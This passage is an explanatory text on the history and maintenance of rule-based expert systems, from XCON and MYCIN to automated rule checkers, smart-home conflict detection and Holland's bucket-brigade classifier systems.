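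Sufficient reasons may be longer than necessary because they have to hold for every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur. If nobody over 60 in the bank's town had a job, Rule 2 would amount to "IF z, THEN yes", and a job would be reason enough. But the solver would still include the home in the explanation, because the reason would also have to hold for applicants over 60 with jobs. Bassan and colleagues mention several ways of relaxing the definition, such as considering only realistic inputs or accepting a reason that nearly always holds. These can make explanations shorter, but someone then has to decide which inputs are realistic, and the rules don't contain that information.

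## What happened when hand-written rule bases grew to thousands of rules?

Rules that only vote don't affect one another, but the rules in the large expert systems of the 1980s chained, competed and deleted one another's facts, as they did in the cold room. These systems could have thousands of rules. The best-known, XCON, worked well for years, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change.

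### Configuring a VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation built its VAX computers to order, typically from about 90 components. In 1978 the company and a group led by John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a program to check the orders. The researchers called it R1, and Digital later called it XCON. For each order, the program worked out which parts to add or replace, then drew diagrams of how everything fitted together.

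Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) recount in *Expert Systems* that Digital had already tried three times to automate this task with ordinary programs. They blame the failures partly on the programming style, which made it hard to understand how the pieces interacted and to add new knowledge. Rules were meant to solve these problems, but XCON later became known for them too.

The first prototype had about 750 OPS5 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts. Digital's factories used the program regularly from January 1980. McDermott (1981) reports in *R1* that the program needed little search because it could recognise what to do at each step. It also made mistakes, and Digital almost cancelled it three times because people had expected it to be an expert from the start. After more than 50 person-years of further work, it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders.

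By then the program had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues classify about 2,500 of the additions. Slightly under 40% were major refinements of the program's existing knowledge, and 10% were minor ones. Another 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the program to new tasks, such as laying out cables. So about half of the growth came from expanding the task.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. They called the program's performance satisfactory but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called its maintenance a "nightmare".

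Digital would have had to do much of this work in any programming language, because a program that describes a company's products has to change when the products do. Wright (1993) cites the company's own estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in R1 changed each year. But each change was also becoming harder to make, and new products don't explain that.

### A serial number and an overloaded box

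Bobrow and colleagues give a typical R1 rule in rough English. If the program is currently putting modules into a backplane (the board they plug into), has chosen which module to try, and certain other conditions hold, then it should start checking panel space for a multiplexer. The rule combines a fact about hardware with a step in a procedure. Its first condition records what stage the program has reached, and its action moves the program to another stage. The rest of the procedure is scattered over other rules.

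Take three simplified rules of this kind:

- PLACE: IF the task is filling the box, a module is waiting and a slot is free, THEN put the module in the slot and update the box's power load.
- LIMIT: IF the task is filling the box and the power load has reached its limit, THEN change the task to starting a second box.
- NEXT: IF the task is filling the box, THEN change the task to checking the cables.

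NEXT works, although it looks wrong because it matches as soon as the task begins. OPS5 chooses one match over another if it uses everything the other uses and something more, so it chooses PLACE or LIMIT over NEXT whenever either matches. In effect, NEXT means "when there is nothing else to do here, check the cables", but the condition "when there is nothing else to do here" comes from the conflict resolution strategy and isn't written in the rule.

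PLACE and LIMIT can also match at the same time. OPS5 then picks the rule that uses the most recent fact. PLACE has just updated the power load, so OPS5 runs LIMIT and the program correctly starts a second box.

Now suppose the modules need serial numbers. An engineer adds a step to the end of PLACE that writes a number on the next module in line. OPS5 changes a fact by deleting it and making a new one, so the numbered module becomes the most recent fact in working memory. PLACE uses that fact and LIMIT does not, so OPS5 chooses PLACE every time and keeps filling the box beyond what its power supply can handle. This would not have happened if the engineer had put the new step before the one that updates the load.

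LIMIT is still correct and unchanged, so an engineer who inspects it will find nothing to repair. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, see this as a general drawback of conflict resolution. Yen and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that rules usually don't specify their function. Someone tidying up this example might well delete NEXT, or give it a condition about modules that changes when it acts.

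### RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit". In RIME, a developer divides configuration into subtasks and assigns each rule to one subtask and one kind of step within it. Some rules propose an operation, such as putting a module in a slot. Others reject proposals, choose among the remaining ones, carry out the chosen operation, or recognise that the subtask has succeeded or failed. RIME fixes the order of these steps, so developers don't have to control the order by adjusting the rules' conditions.

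In the example, PLACE would only propose a placement, and LIMIT would reject any proposal to add a module to a box at its power limit. The rejection would come before the placement, no matter how recently a module had been numbered. NEXT would become a rule that recognises when the box is finished, and it would have to define "finished". Rules that do the same kind of work can still compete with one another, but a maintainer has fewer of them to compare.

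Digital was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed it in 1987, so they evaluated its potential to be easier to maintain. That is weaker evidence than several years of records showing that changes took less time. Two years later, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), by members of the company's team, recounted a decade of lessons and described a core of several configuration systems. Digital had evidently decided that the approach was worth extending, which is better evidence that the systems paid for themselves than that RIME had made them easy to change.

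### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN had only hundreds of rules, but Clancey (1981) reported in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rules found them hard to modify. William Clancey had joined the project in 1975, and his paper gives a detailed account of what a readable rule base can leave out.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To find out which organism is causing an infection, it looks for rules that draw conclusions about the organism and then tries to establish their conditions, either through other rules or by asking the doctor. The doctor can reply to a question with WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and learns the following:

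| Reason for asking | Rule that MYCIN cites |
|---|---|
| to learn whether the patient is immunosuppressed | 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed |
| to learn whether the patient has received corticosteroids | 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them |
| to learn which organism is causing the infection | 543: in bacterial meningitis, corticosteroids point to *E. coli* or two other bacteria |

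This is an accurate and fairly complete explanation of how the question bears on the diagnosis. *Explanation as a Topic* mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

The limits became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One of the rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could report that it had used this rule, but it couldn't explain to a student why the rule was right. The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens a child's teeth, but the rule base didn't include this. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that soon after joining the project, he understood every word of the rule but couldn't see why it was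 correct.

The omission was reasonable because the link between the drug and the teeth is the same for every patient, so a program that only has to prescribe doesn't need to check it each time. Many physicians couldn't readily supply the missing steps either. When Clancey's group asked them to justify rules they followed, they often answered slowly and tentatively.

But somebody who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. If an infection is likely to kill a child, saving the child matters more than avoiding stained teeth. People who maintain the rules also need to know the reasons for them. One MYCIN rule contains a table that converts five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid into degrees of belief about four types of meningitis. An expert summarised the table by saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Clancey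 thought a physician new to MYCIN would need this kind of explanation before daring to change the numbers.

It is less clear how much explanation to store. Tracing the reasons behind the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds, and hardly anyone wants that much detail. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects the rule to a pattern they already know, such as "this drug does something undesirable to the body". He tested the idea with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Readers still had to know the remaining steps, such as how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

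### A procedure hidden in a list of conditions

The rule about alcoholism, number 535, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for either of two bacteria. In logic, the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference. But MYCIN checks them one at a time, and checking one can set off a long chain of other rules or a question to the doctor. Because the meningitis condition comes first, MYCIN determines what the infection is before it asks about drinking. The age condition is there to prevent a silly question. If the last two conditions were swapped, the diagnosis would be the same, but MYCIN might ask whether a five-year-old was an alcoholic, unless it already knew the child's age.

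Only the fifth condition is the evidence the rule is about. The first three set the context and the fourth screens the fifth, but all five have the same form.

The order of the rules also affects the order of the questions, but it has no medical meaning. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and each rule's number depends only on when somebody entered it. If MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids, that is because rule 535 comes before rule 543. A student watching a consultation would therefore have no sign of which parts of the question order reflect medical judgement and which are accidental.

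Rule 92, which starts the consultation, has conditions that work as commands to gather information about cultures, determine whether the organisms in them need treatment, and consider whether treatment should cover any other organisms. Clancey recovered a plan by tracing the order in which MYCIN settles its goals. The program first determines whether there is an infection, then what kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated, and so on until it reaches particular bacteria. A teacher would explain this general-to-specific strategy early, but no rule in MYCIN describes it because it results from the order of conditions in many rules.

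### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separates diagnostic strategy from medical knowledge. The strategy consists of rules about how to diagnose, which are grouped into tasks and mention no diseases. For example, a rule for common causes is followed by "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The medical part contains the rules that link evidence to diseases, and explicit hierarchies of diseases and findings. Labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual cause" connect the two parts.

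Suppose NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis. The strategy rule uses the label "unusual causes" to look up the relevant groups of bacteria, which include gram-negative rods, and adds them to the program's list of hypotheses. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for gram-negative rods. The hierarchy of findings lists a low count as one way of being a compromised host, so the program first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, as a doctor would, and then asks about the count. The program can now print the reason for this order.

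Davis had earlier added meta-rules to MYCIN, which are rules about the order in which to try other rules, but they made control only partly explicit. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning one group of bacteria before rules mentioning another. The principle behind it was to consider common causes first, but the meta-rule didn't state that principle, so every other type of infection would have needed its own version. By the mid-1980s, the wish for explicit control was widespread enough that *Representation in Knowledge Based Systems* (1985) listed it among its candidate design principles.

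To separate out the strategy, Clancey's group spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, finding out what each condition was for. Clancey warned that a language like this might turn medical experts into taxonomists of their own knowledge. A rule base would presumably have been even harder to untangle if the people who wrote it had left.

His later notes describe another, subtler drawback. One of NEOMYCIN's general strategies is to ask broad questions before narrow ones. Replacing this strategy with the precise conditions under which it is sensible, such as being in a hurry when the finding is rare, would make the reasoning more explicit. But the program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether anybody is in a hurry. It might also fail to apply the strategy where it would have helped.

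### Was it the rules or how people organised them?

This history may show that rule bases do not scale, or only that badly organised ones do not. The designs of RIME and NEOMYCIN support the second reading. Both kept rules and recorded what each rule was for, which suggests that their designers, who knew the old systems well, did not blame the IF-THEN form itself. XCON is also hard to call a failure, since Bobrow and colleagues judged its upkeep costly but "very worthwhile".

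Rules make it easy to leave out how knowledge is organised. MYCIN's language had no way to record that a white cell count is part of a complete blood count, or even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The program ran well without such facts, so its developers had little reason to notice the omission.

Bench-Capon and Coenen show how an expert's rule can be hard to update when the law changes. One section of British law gave a pension to anybody who was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and another set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An official handling claims might combine the two into "men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888". This rule is short, correct and easy to apply, but if Parliament changed the pensionable age, nothing in the rule would show that it depended on the amended section. Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend writing one rule for each provision,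 so that people can find the rule to update when a provision is amended.

Bench-Capon and Coenen tried this on claims for work injuries at British Coal, where court judgments, regulations, company policies and other developments could require around a hundred changes a year. Critics had objected that a useful system also needs expertise about how to interpret the law, and that adding it would destroy the match between rules and text. They answered that the expertise here is also written down, as guidance for clerks, and can be treated the same way. That seems plausible for a large bureaucracy but less so for medicine, where experts often couldn't state their reasons. Some of the maintenance tools existed only as rough specifications, so the project is better evidence for the design than for its benefit.

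*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes an OPS5 program that turned astronomers' requests into detailed parameters for scheduling the telescope. It went into operation in December 1985. Eight months later, its main designer handed it over to a colleague who had done little work on it. The rules were grouped by seven goals, with the rules for each goal or subgoal in a single file. To add a rule for merging exposures, the new maintainer could open the right file and find several examples to copy.

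The files did not show how a new rule would affect the rest of the system. Lindenmayer and colleagues called this a formidable problem for a maintainer who didn't know the system's structure well. They proposed linking two rules whenever one creates or deletes a fact that the other reads, like the arrows between the pump's messages, and measuring how entangled a rule base is by dividing the number of links by the square of the number of rules. For 6,200 rules, that square is about 38 million, so even if only one possible link in a thousand existed, a maintainer would have some 38,000 links to keep in mind.

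Ripple-down rules are a stronger example. Paul Compton and his colleagues developed them in Australia in the late 1980s, after struggling to maintain a program that interpreted thyroid tests. When the system gives a wrong answer, an expert supplies the right one and picks out the features that distinguish this case from the one that prompted the faulty rule. The program adds a new rule as an exception to the faulty one and checks it only when the faulty rule has matched, so it can't affect other cases. In the early 1990s, a pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used this method to build a system called PEIRS, which grew to roughly 2,000 rules while the hospital was using it.

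These cases suggest that having thousands of hand-written rules does not by itself make a rule base unmanageable. It is unclear how much the organisation of the rules helped, because nobody maintained the same knowledge in both a flat and a structured rule base for several years and compared the effort. The tasks also differed, since PEIRS interpreted one set of test results at a time, whereas XCON had to build up a configuration in which each choice affected later ones.

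Structure may not prevent every kind of decay, either. In MYCIN, the concept of a "significant" organism gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination, because rule authors kept using it for whatever they wanted to influence. Clancey first thought a more principled representation would avoid this, but in his notes ten years later he regarded it as inherent in how representations change.

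A rule base can be easy to change but still hard to understand. The pathologist who extended PEIRS needed to look only at the current case and the rule that had got it wrong. But finding everything the system concluded about a given disease would have meant following exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, through the entire rule base.

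## What can automatic checks establish about a rule base?

A program can follow exceptions through 2,000 rules much faster than a person can. Programs that check rule bases date from the early 1980s. The first ones compared rules with one another, and later ones search through everything the rules could do together.

### Comparing rules

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a checker that they first published in 1982. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. They argued that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors, and that a half-built system may not be able to run any. Their checker therefore reads the rules without running them. It looks for four kinds of anomaly:

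- Conflict: two rules match in the same situation and give conflicting results.
- Redundancy: two rules match in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other matches whenever it does.
- Missing rules: a situation calls for a conclusion, but no rule supplies it.

The program first groups the rules that determine the same thing, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. It then makes a table with a row for every combination of the values that those rules test. In one example, an engineer wanted to check for errors after adding one rule about the drug Cytoxan and deleting another. The rules tested whether the blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation, so the table had eight rows. Of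 the four rows in which the blood counts called for a lower dose, two had no rule and a third had two rules that gave different doses.

The same method finds a gap in the rules for the cold room. HEAT and SAVE are the only rules that switch the heating, and between them they test whether the room is cold, whether the heating is on and whether the window is open. HEAT covers two of the eight combinations and SAVE another two. Three of the remaining four need no action. In the last one, the room is warm, the window is shut and the heating is on, but no rule turns it off. A table makes this gap obvious, but it is easy to miss when reading a list of rules because each rule makes sense.

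However, the conflict check finds no conflict in the cold room, even though HEAT and SAVE switch the heating on and off all winter. The two rules do opposite things, but HEAT matches only when the heating is off and SAVE only when it is on. They never match at the same time, so they are not in conflict by the definition above.

An anomaly also isn't always an error. Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of the three inconsistencies that is certain to be a mistake. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN, which stops after one rule succeeds, until somebody changes one of the pair and forgets the other. With MYCIN's certainty factors, redundant rules would count the same evidence twice, so two copies of a rule with a factor of 0.5 would combine to 0.75. Subsumption may be deliberate, if an expert wants a more specific rule to add a little weight. The search for missing rules assumes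 that every combination of conditions needs a rule, even combinations that shouldn't occur, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant.

The checker therefore only displayed its findings, and an expert decided which of them mattered. Even a senseless finding could be useful. When the program proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the resulting discussion showed that several yes-or-no values were alternatives to one another and belonged in a single variable.

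To recognise a conflict, a checker has to take into account how the system chooses between rules. In the Cytoxan table, a default rule and a more specific rule gave different doses in the same row. The program did not report a conflict, because ONCOCIN labels its default rules and tries them last. The door controller's two rules have no such labels, so a checker that did not account for bids would report a conflict between the default and its exception.

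Later checkers looked for more kinds of anomaly. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for expert systems built with Lockheed's software. It also searched for circular chains of rules, conclusions that nothing uses, and conditions that neither a rule nor the user can satisfy. A later article, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, adds unnecessary conditions to the list. If one rule is "IF A AND B, THEN C" and another is "IF A AND NOT B, THEN C", the condition on B is unnecessary in both.

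Circular chains can also be deliberate. CHECK's test would report the pump's rules R2 and R3 as circular, but the system uses their loop to store the fact that somebody pressed start. The report would be accurate, but it would not show that the stop button fails on odd cycles.

Comparing rules two at a time misses problems that appear only when three are considered together. For example, the bank's third rule, which would lend to anyone with a home and a job, is redundant because rules 1 and 2 together cover all of those applicants. Neither does alone, so comparing the third rule with each in turn doesn't reveal the redundancy. A table of every combination of inputs would show it, but each new yes-or-no input doubles the size of the table, and thirty inputs need about a billion rows.

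ONCOCIN's tables were also small enough that both the engineers and the cancer specialists found them much easier to interpret than rules displayed one after another. This was the team's impression, not an experimental result, but it fits the cold room example, where the gap appears as soon as someone writes out the eight combinations.

These checks cannot show that a dose is medically right. They are a form of verification, and *Expert System Verification and Validation* repeats the well-known definition that "verification means building the system right". A rule base with no anomalies may still be the wrong system.

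### Does it stop, and does the order matter?

Databases also have IF-THEN rules. When the data changes, such a rule checks a condition and may then make further changes, which can trigger other rules. In 1992, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published a method for analysing the rules of Starburst, an experimental database system at IBM. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a later remark of theirs that the behaviour of rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer". They wanted to determine, among other things, whether the rules always stop (termination) and whether they always reach the same final result, whatever order they run in (confluence).

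A test for termination draws an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's action could trigger the second. If the arrows form no cycle, no rule can cause itself to act again, even indirectly, so the rules must stop. The test is quick and needs only the text of the rules. No test can settle the question for every rule base, but this one is never wrong when it shows that the rules will stop.

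It does raise false alarms. In the cold room, HEAT and SAVE can trigger each other, and so can AIR and SHUT, so the graph shows two cycles that look the same. The heating rules do keep triggering each other for as long as the room is cold and the window is open. The window rules cannot, because AIR needs stuffy air and SHUT needs fresh air. After one fires, the other cannot fire until the air changes.

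A programmer can often show that a cycle of rules will end by finding a step that can happen only a limited number of times. Suppose a rule cuts any salary above 100,000 by a tenth whenever that salary changes. The cut is a change, so the rule can trigger itself. But a salary of 150,000 drops below 100,000 after four cuts, and the rule stops. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein left arguments of this kind to the programmer.

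A rule base that always stops may still not be confluent. Suppose that the arrival of an order triggers two rules:

- SHIP: IF the order is marked "new", THEN delete "new" and add "shipped".
- BILL: IF the order is marked "new", THEN add "invoiced".

If BILL acts first, the order is invoiced and shipped. If SHIP acts first, the "new" mark is gone when the system checks BILL's condition, and the customer never gets an invoice. Neither rule can trigger the other, so the graph has no arrows and the rules are certain to stop. If the system tried BILL first, every test run would succeed, and the company might learn about the problem only after a software update made the system try SHIP first.

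To check for confluence, a program tests each pair of rules to see whether swapping their order could change the result. The order does not matter if neither rule triggers the other or changes anything that the other reads or writes. SHIP deletes a mark that BILL reads, so this pair fails. If every pair passes and the rules always stop, the final result is the same in any order, however many rules there are. Checking pairs is enough because the mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that a process that always stops has a unique end result if, whenever two different steps are possible, there is some way to continue from each to the same state.

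Pairs of rules can also fail this test when their order makes no difference, as with two rules that each add one to the same total. If a pair fails, the programmer can give one rule priority, for example by making BILL always act before SHIP. This complicates the analysis, which must then also cover the rules that the pair might trigger.

Confluence guarantees only that the result is consistent. If somebody deleted the BILL rule, the remaining rule would be confluent, but no customer would get an invoice.

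### Searching for a violation

The owner of a system usually has a more specific question, such as whether the heating is ever on while the window is open. Model checking can answer it. A person states the property that should always hold, and a program starts from the initial state and works out every state that could come next, allowing for outside events such as the air becoming fresh. It then does the same for each new state. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, it has proved that the property holds for every possible sequence of events, which no number of test runs could do.

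In the cold room, the program would find a two-step counterexample in which HEAT turns the heating on and AIR opens the window. The same two steps are still possible after one of the original repairs, which adds "and the window is shut" to HEAT. The property may be too strict, since SAVE turns the heating off again on the next cycle. It might be better to require that the heating never comes on while the window is already open. Checking this would distinguish the two original repairs, which both seemed to work. Adding the condition to HEAT guarantees it, but moving SHUT to the top of the list does not, because the heating still flickers until the air is fresh.

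Suppose the householder wants the strict property to hold and also adds "and the heating is off" to AIR. The window can now open only when the heating is off, and the heating can come on only when the window is shut, so the strict property holds. But on the cold, stuffy morning, HEAT acts first. Only SAVE can turn the heating off, and it acts only when the window is open, but AIR can't open the window while the heating is on. The heating therefore stays on permanently, the window stays shut and the air stays stuffy.

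A model checker would report no violation. To discover the problem, the householder would have to think of another property to check, such as whether stuffy air always eventually leads to an open window. Model checkers can test this kind of property too.

Counterexamples are easy to follow because they consist of particular rules acting in a particular order, but each one explains only a single failure. A model checker used to check whether pressing stop always stops the pump could return a start at cycle 0 and a stop at cycle 1. This counterexample is correct, but it doesn't show that after a second start on an odd cycle, a single press of stop never works.

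### Rules written by residents

Smart-home platforms such as Samsung SmartThings and Home Assistant let residents write their own rules, typically with a trigger, an optional condition and an action. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) notes that rules that are each correct can have unexpected consequences when run together. According to *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018), one rule's action can interfere with another rule's trigger, condition or action. For example, a rule that turns on a light may trigger another that turns lights off when the room is bright, so the light flashes. Some tools for finding such problems closely resemble the 1980s checkers. *A Visual Block Programming Environment for Home Assistant*, a 2026 progress report, proposes checking automations for redundancy, inconsistency and circularity.

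Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, give an example that takes three routines, which are short lists of commands:

- At 8 pm, turn on the outdoor camera, lock the door and turn on the porch light.
- At 1 am, turn off the porch light.
- After ten minutes without motion, turn off the floodlight.

The resident wants the porch light or the floodlight to be on whenever the camera is on. If the camera is off and both lights are on at first, any two of the routines are safe together, but all three can leave the camera on with both lights off. An earlier tool, TapChecker, compares routines only in pairs. Menezes and colleagues extended it to look for conflicts among three, then tested it on 17 routines with safety requirements that each took two or three routines to violate. As the number of requirements that took three routines to violate rose from one to four, the share of violations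 that the extended tool missed rose from 3.4% to 12.2%, while their own tool, Knox, missed none.

A large home has too many possibilities to check them all. Thirty devices with four settings each have over 10^18 combined states. Several routines may also run at once, so their commands can interleave. Three routines of three commands each can interleave in 1,680 ways, and seven routines of seven commands each in about 7 × 10^36.

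Knox considers only how far each routine has got, rather than going through these orders one by one. This gives 64 combinations in the smaller case and about two million in the larger. If the routines disagree about a device at that point, or haven't set it, Knox assumes whatever setting is worst for the requirement. Menezes and colleagues proved that this approach never misses a violation. It can raise false alarms, because the worst settings of two devices may require orders of events that cannot both happen. In tests with two or three short routines, fewer than 4% of the alarms were false. The rate for bigger sets is unknown, since measuring it would require the exhaustive search that Knox avoids.

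The guarantee assumes, among other things, that devices never fail and that only commands change their state. It therefore doesn't cover a heater that warms the room until a rule opens the window, after which the room cools and the heater comes on again. It also doesn't cover an example from *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), in which a robot vacuum cleaner passes through the hall and sets off a motion sensor. One rule treats the motion as a sign that somebody is present, and another unlocks the front door when somebody is present during the day. No rule states that the vacuum cleaner can set off the sensor, so a check of the rules' text alone can't establish it.

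Marghalani and colleagues tested how much such links matter. They adapted rules from public collections and platform documentation and distributed 203 of them among 70 simulated apartments. Although the average apartment had only about three rules, 88 of the 203 were involved in a conflict. The researchers put the apartments together themselves, so this isn't an estimate for real homes. The kinds of conflict are more informative. In 38 cases, rules gave contradictory commands to the same device. Another 31 cases arose through a condition such as temperature or light, and 19 through the physical arrangement of the devices.

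| Method | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115 sound rules) |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC², an earlier checker that reads rule text | 38 | 14 |
| VISCR, another such checker | 33 | 14 |
| Language model with rule text | 42 | 14 |
| Same model with a graph of devices and their effects | 70 | 20 |
| Same model with the graph and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

Marghalani and colleagues had to rebuild the two earlier checkers from published descriptions, so the originals might have done somewhat better. They also say the absence of false alarms in the last row is probably optimistic, because the worked examples closely matched the test patterns. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is the most convincing, since only the graph changed. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025, and a newer one might infer that vacuum cleaners set off motion sensors. But no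 model can infer from the rules which smart plug powers the security camera, so somebody has to record that.

The 14 false alarms from the two checkers resemble the harmless anomalies in ONCOCIN. One pair of rules turned a grow-light on below 200 lux and off above 800 lux, so the two rules could never act at once. In another pair, a smoke alarm correctly unlocked a door that a routine rule kept locked.

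Recording every physical link by hand is a lot of work for a resident. *SIGFRID* (Cimino and Deufemia, 2025) uses language models to supply the causal links, then searches the resulting graph for interference. On real rule sets from SmartThings and IFTTT, another automation service, this method improved on earlier ones by more than 21% in F1, a score that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The graph would still lack any link the language model failed to suggest.

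Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TAPFixer*, repaired problems as well as finding them. They model-checked 1,177 rules from home-automation apps against 53 properties, including that the heater should be off when nobody is at home. In one example, an open window can cool the room below 16°C and so trigger a rule that turns the heater on in an empty house. To catch this, they modelled how devices affect temperature, smoke, humidity and six other physical quantities. They used ranges for these effects, based partly on measurements in a few homes, and warned that the model may be less accurate in a different home.

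TAPFixer finds a repair by checking the opposite property, in this case that the heater should be on when nobody is at home. A counterexample is a sequence of events in which the heater is off in an empty house, which is what the resident wants. The existing rules may not allow any such sequence, so the program first loosens the model to allow more sequences and then discards those that could not really happen. In the example, the remaining sequence led to two changes: turning the heater off when the resident leaves, and letting the 16°C rule act only if somebody is at home. Such repairs fixed 86.65% of the problems found.

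The repaired heater rule is safer but harder to understand by itself. Like HEAT with its extra condition about the window, it now contains a condition that it needs because of what other rules do. Unless the resident records the checked property with the rules, somebody who later tidies them up can't tell why the condition is there.

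## What changed when the rules were learned rather than written?

When people write a rule, somebody knows why each condition is there, even if nobody records it, but a learned rule never had reasons of that kind. In Holland's classifier systems, an algorithm creates new rules by recombining old ones at random, and a rule survives if its strength, a numerical score, stays high enough. Understanding what a learned rule contributes therefore starts with understanding what its strength means.

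### The bucket brigade

It is easy to reward the rule that acts just before a success, but harder to reward the earlier rules that made the success possible. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, treats the rules as traders. A rule that wins the bidding pays its bid to the rules that posted the messages it matched, and they divide the payment equally. On the next cycle it may receive payments itself, from rules that match its own message. If a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active at that moment share it. For each rule that acts,

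new strength = strength − bid + payments received + share of any reward

Suppose a robot earns 100 whenever it reaches a charger behind a locked door. Three rules act in sequence: UNLOCK's message triggers OPEN, and OPEN's message triggers ENTER. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. On the first pass, OPEN pays 10 to UNLOCK, ENTER pays 10 to OPEN, and ENTER receives the reward. UNLOCK also pays 10, but this 10 leaves the system because the message UNLOCK matched came from a detector.

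| After pass | UNLOCK | OPEN | ENTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 101 | 125 | 344 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |

All three strengths approach 1,000, where each rule gives up 100 and receives 100. But credit moves back only one rule per pass, so OPEN gains nothing until the second pass and UNLOCK gains nothing until the third. ENTER's strength exceeds 900 after 21 passes, OPEN's after 37 and UNLOCK's after 51.

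Holland accepted that credit takes about n passes to reach a rule n steps before the reward, but he thought a general rule could shorten the delay. If UNLOCK's message also triggers a general rule that stays active until the robot is charging, that rule shares in the reward on the first pass and gives UNLOCK more credit on the second. The whole scheme was attractive because it needed no record of which rules had acted.

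### Breeding rules

The bucket brigade can only rate existing rules. To create new ones, Holland used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It picks two parents at random, favouring strong rules, then cuts both at the same point and swaps the ends. Occasionally it also changes a symbol. The two offspring replace existing rules, usually weak ones. Take these parents, in which the last digit is the action:

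- IF 11##, THEN 1.
- IF 0#01, THEN 0.

Cutting both after the second symbol gives two new rules:

- IF 1101, THEN 0.
- IF 0###, THEN 1.

The first rule matches one of the four messages that 11## matches and takes the opposite action, so it might prove a useful exception. The second rule contradicts 0#01 wherever 0#01 matches. Nobody intended either result, and the system keeps a rule if it earns enough reward.

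### What strength measures

Strength helps to determine which rules act, which reproduce and which the algorithm deletes. It is also the only sign of a rule's quality available to a person reading the rule base. But it measures the reward a rule receives, which depends on the other rules it works with.

Suppose the algorithm produces a rule called BLUFF, which posts the same message as UNLOCK without turning the key. Holland considered parasites of this kind. OPEN also requires the door to be unlocked, so when BLUFF acts alone, OPEN does not follow and BLUFF does not recover its bid. Repeated losses eventually remove BLUFF from the competition.

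Holland called the case where both rules act at once more interesting, but did not pursue it. In that case, OPEN divides its payment of 100 between them, so each receives 50 and settles at a strength of 500. UNLOCK has lost half its strength although it does the same thing as before, and BLUFF is just as strong although it does nothing useful. Deleting BLUFF would do no harm, whereas deleting UNLOCK would leave the robot outside, but their equal strengths do not reflect this difference.

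A rule's strength also doesn't show how reliable the rule is. A rule that receives a reward of 100 every time settles at about the same strength as one that receives 200 half the time and nothing otherwise. Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, models the rules as bidders in a market and calls such bidding risk-neutral. He blames it for instability in both long chains and default hierarchies.

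Holland had expected default hierarchies to emerge by themselves. When an exception outbids a default that is about to make a mistake, the default loses no strength for the mistake, so both rules benefit. This argument is sound only if the exception keeps winning. In the door controller, it wins only until the default becomes five times as strong as the exception.

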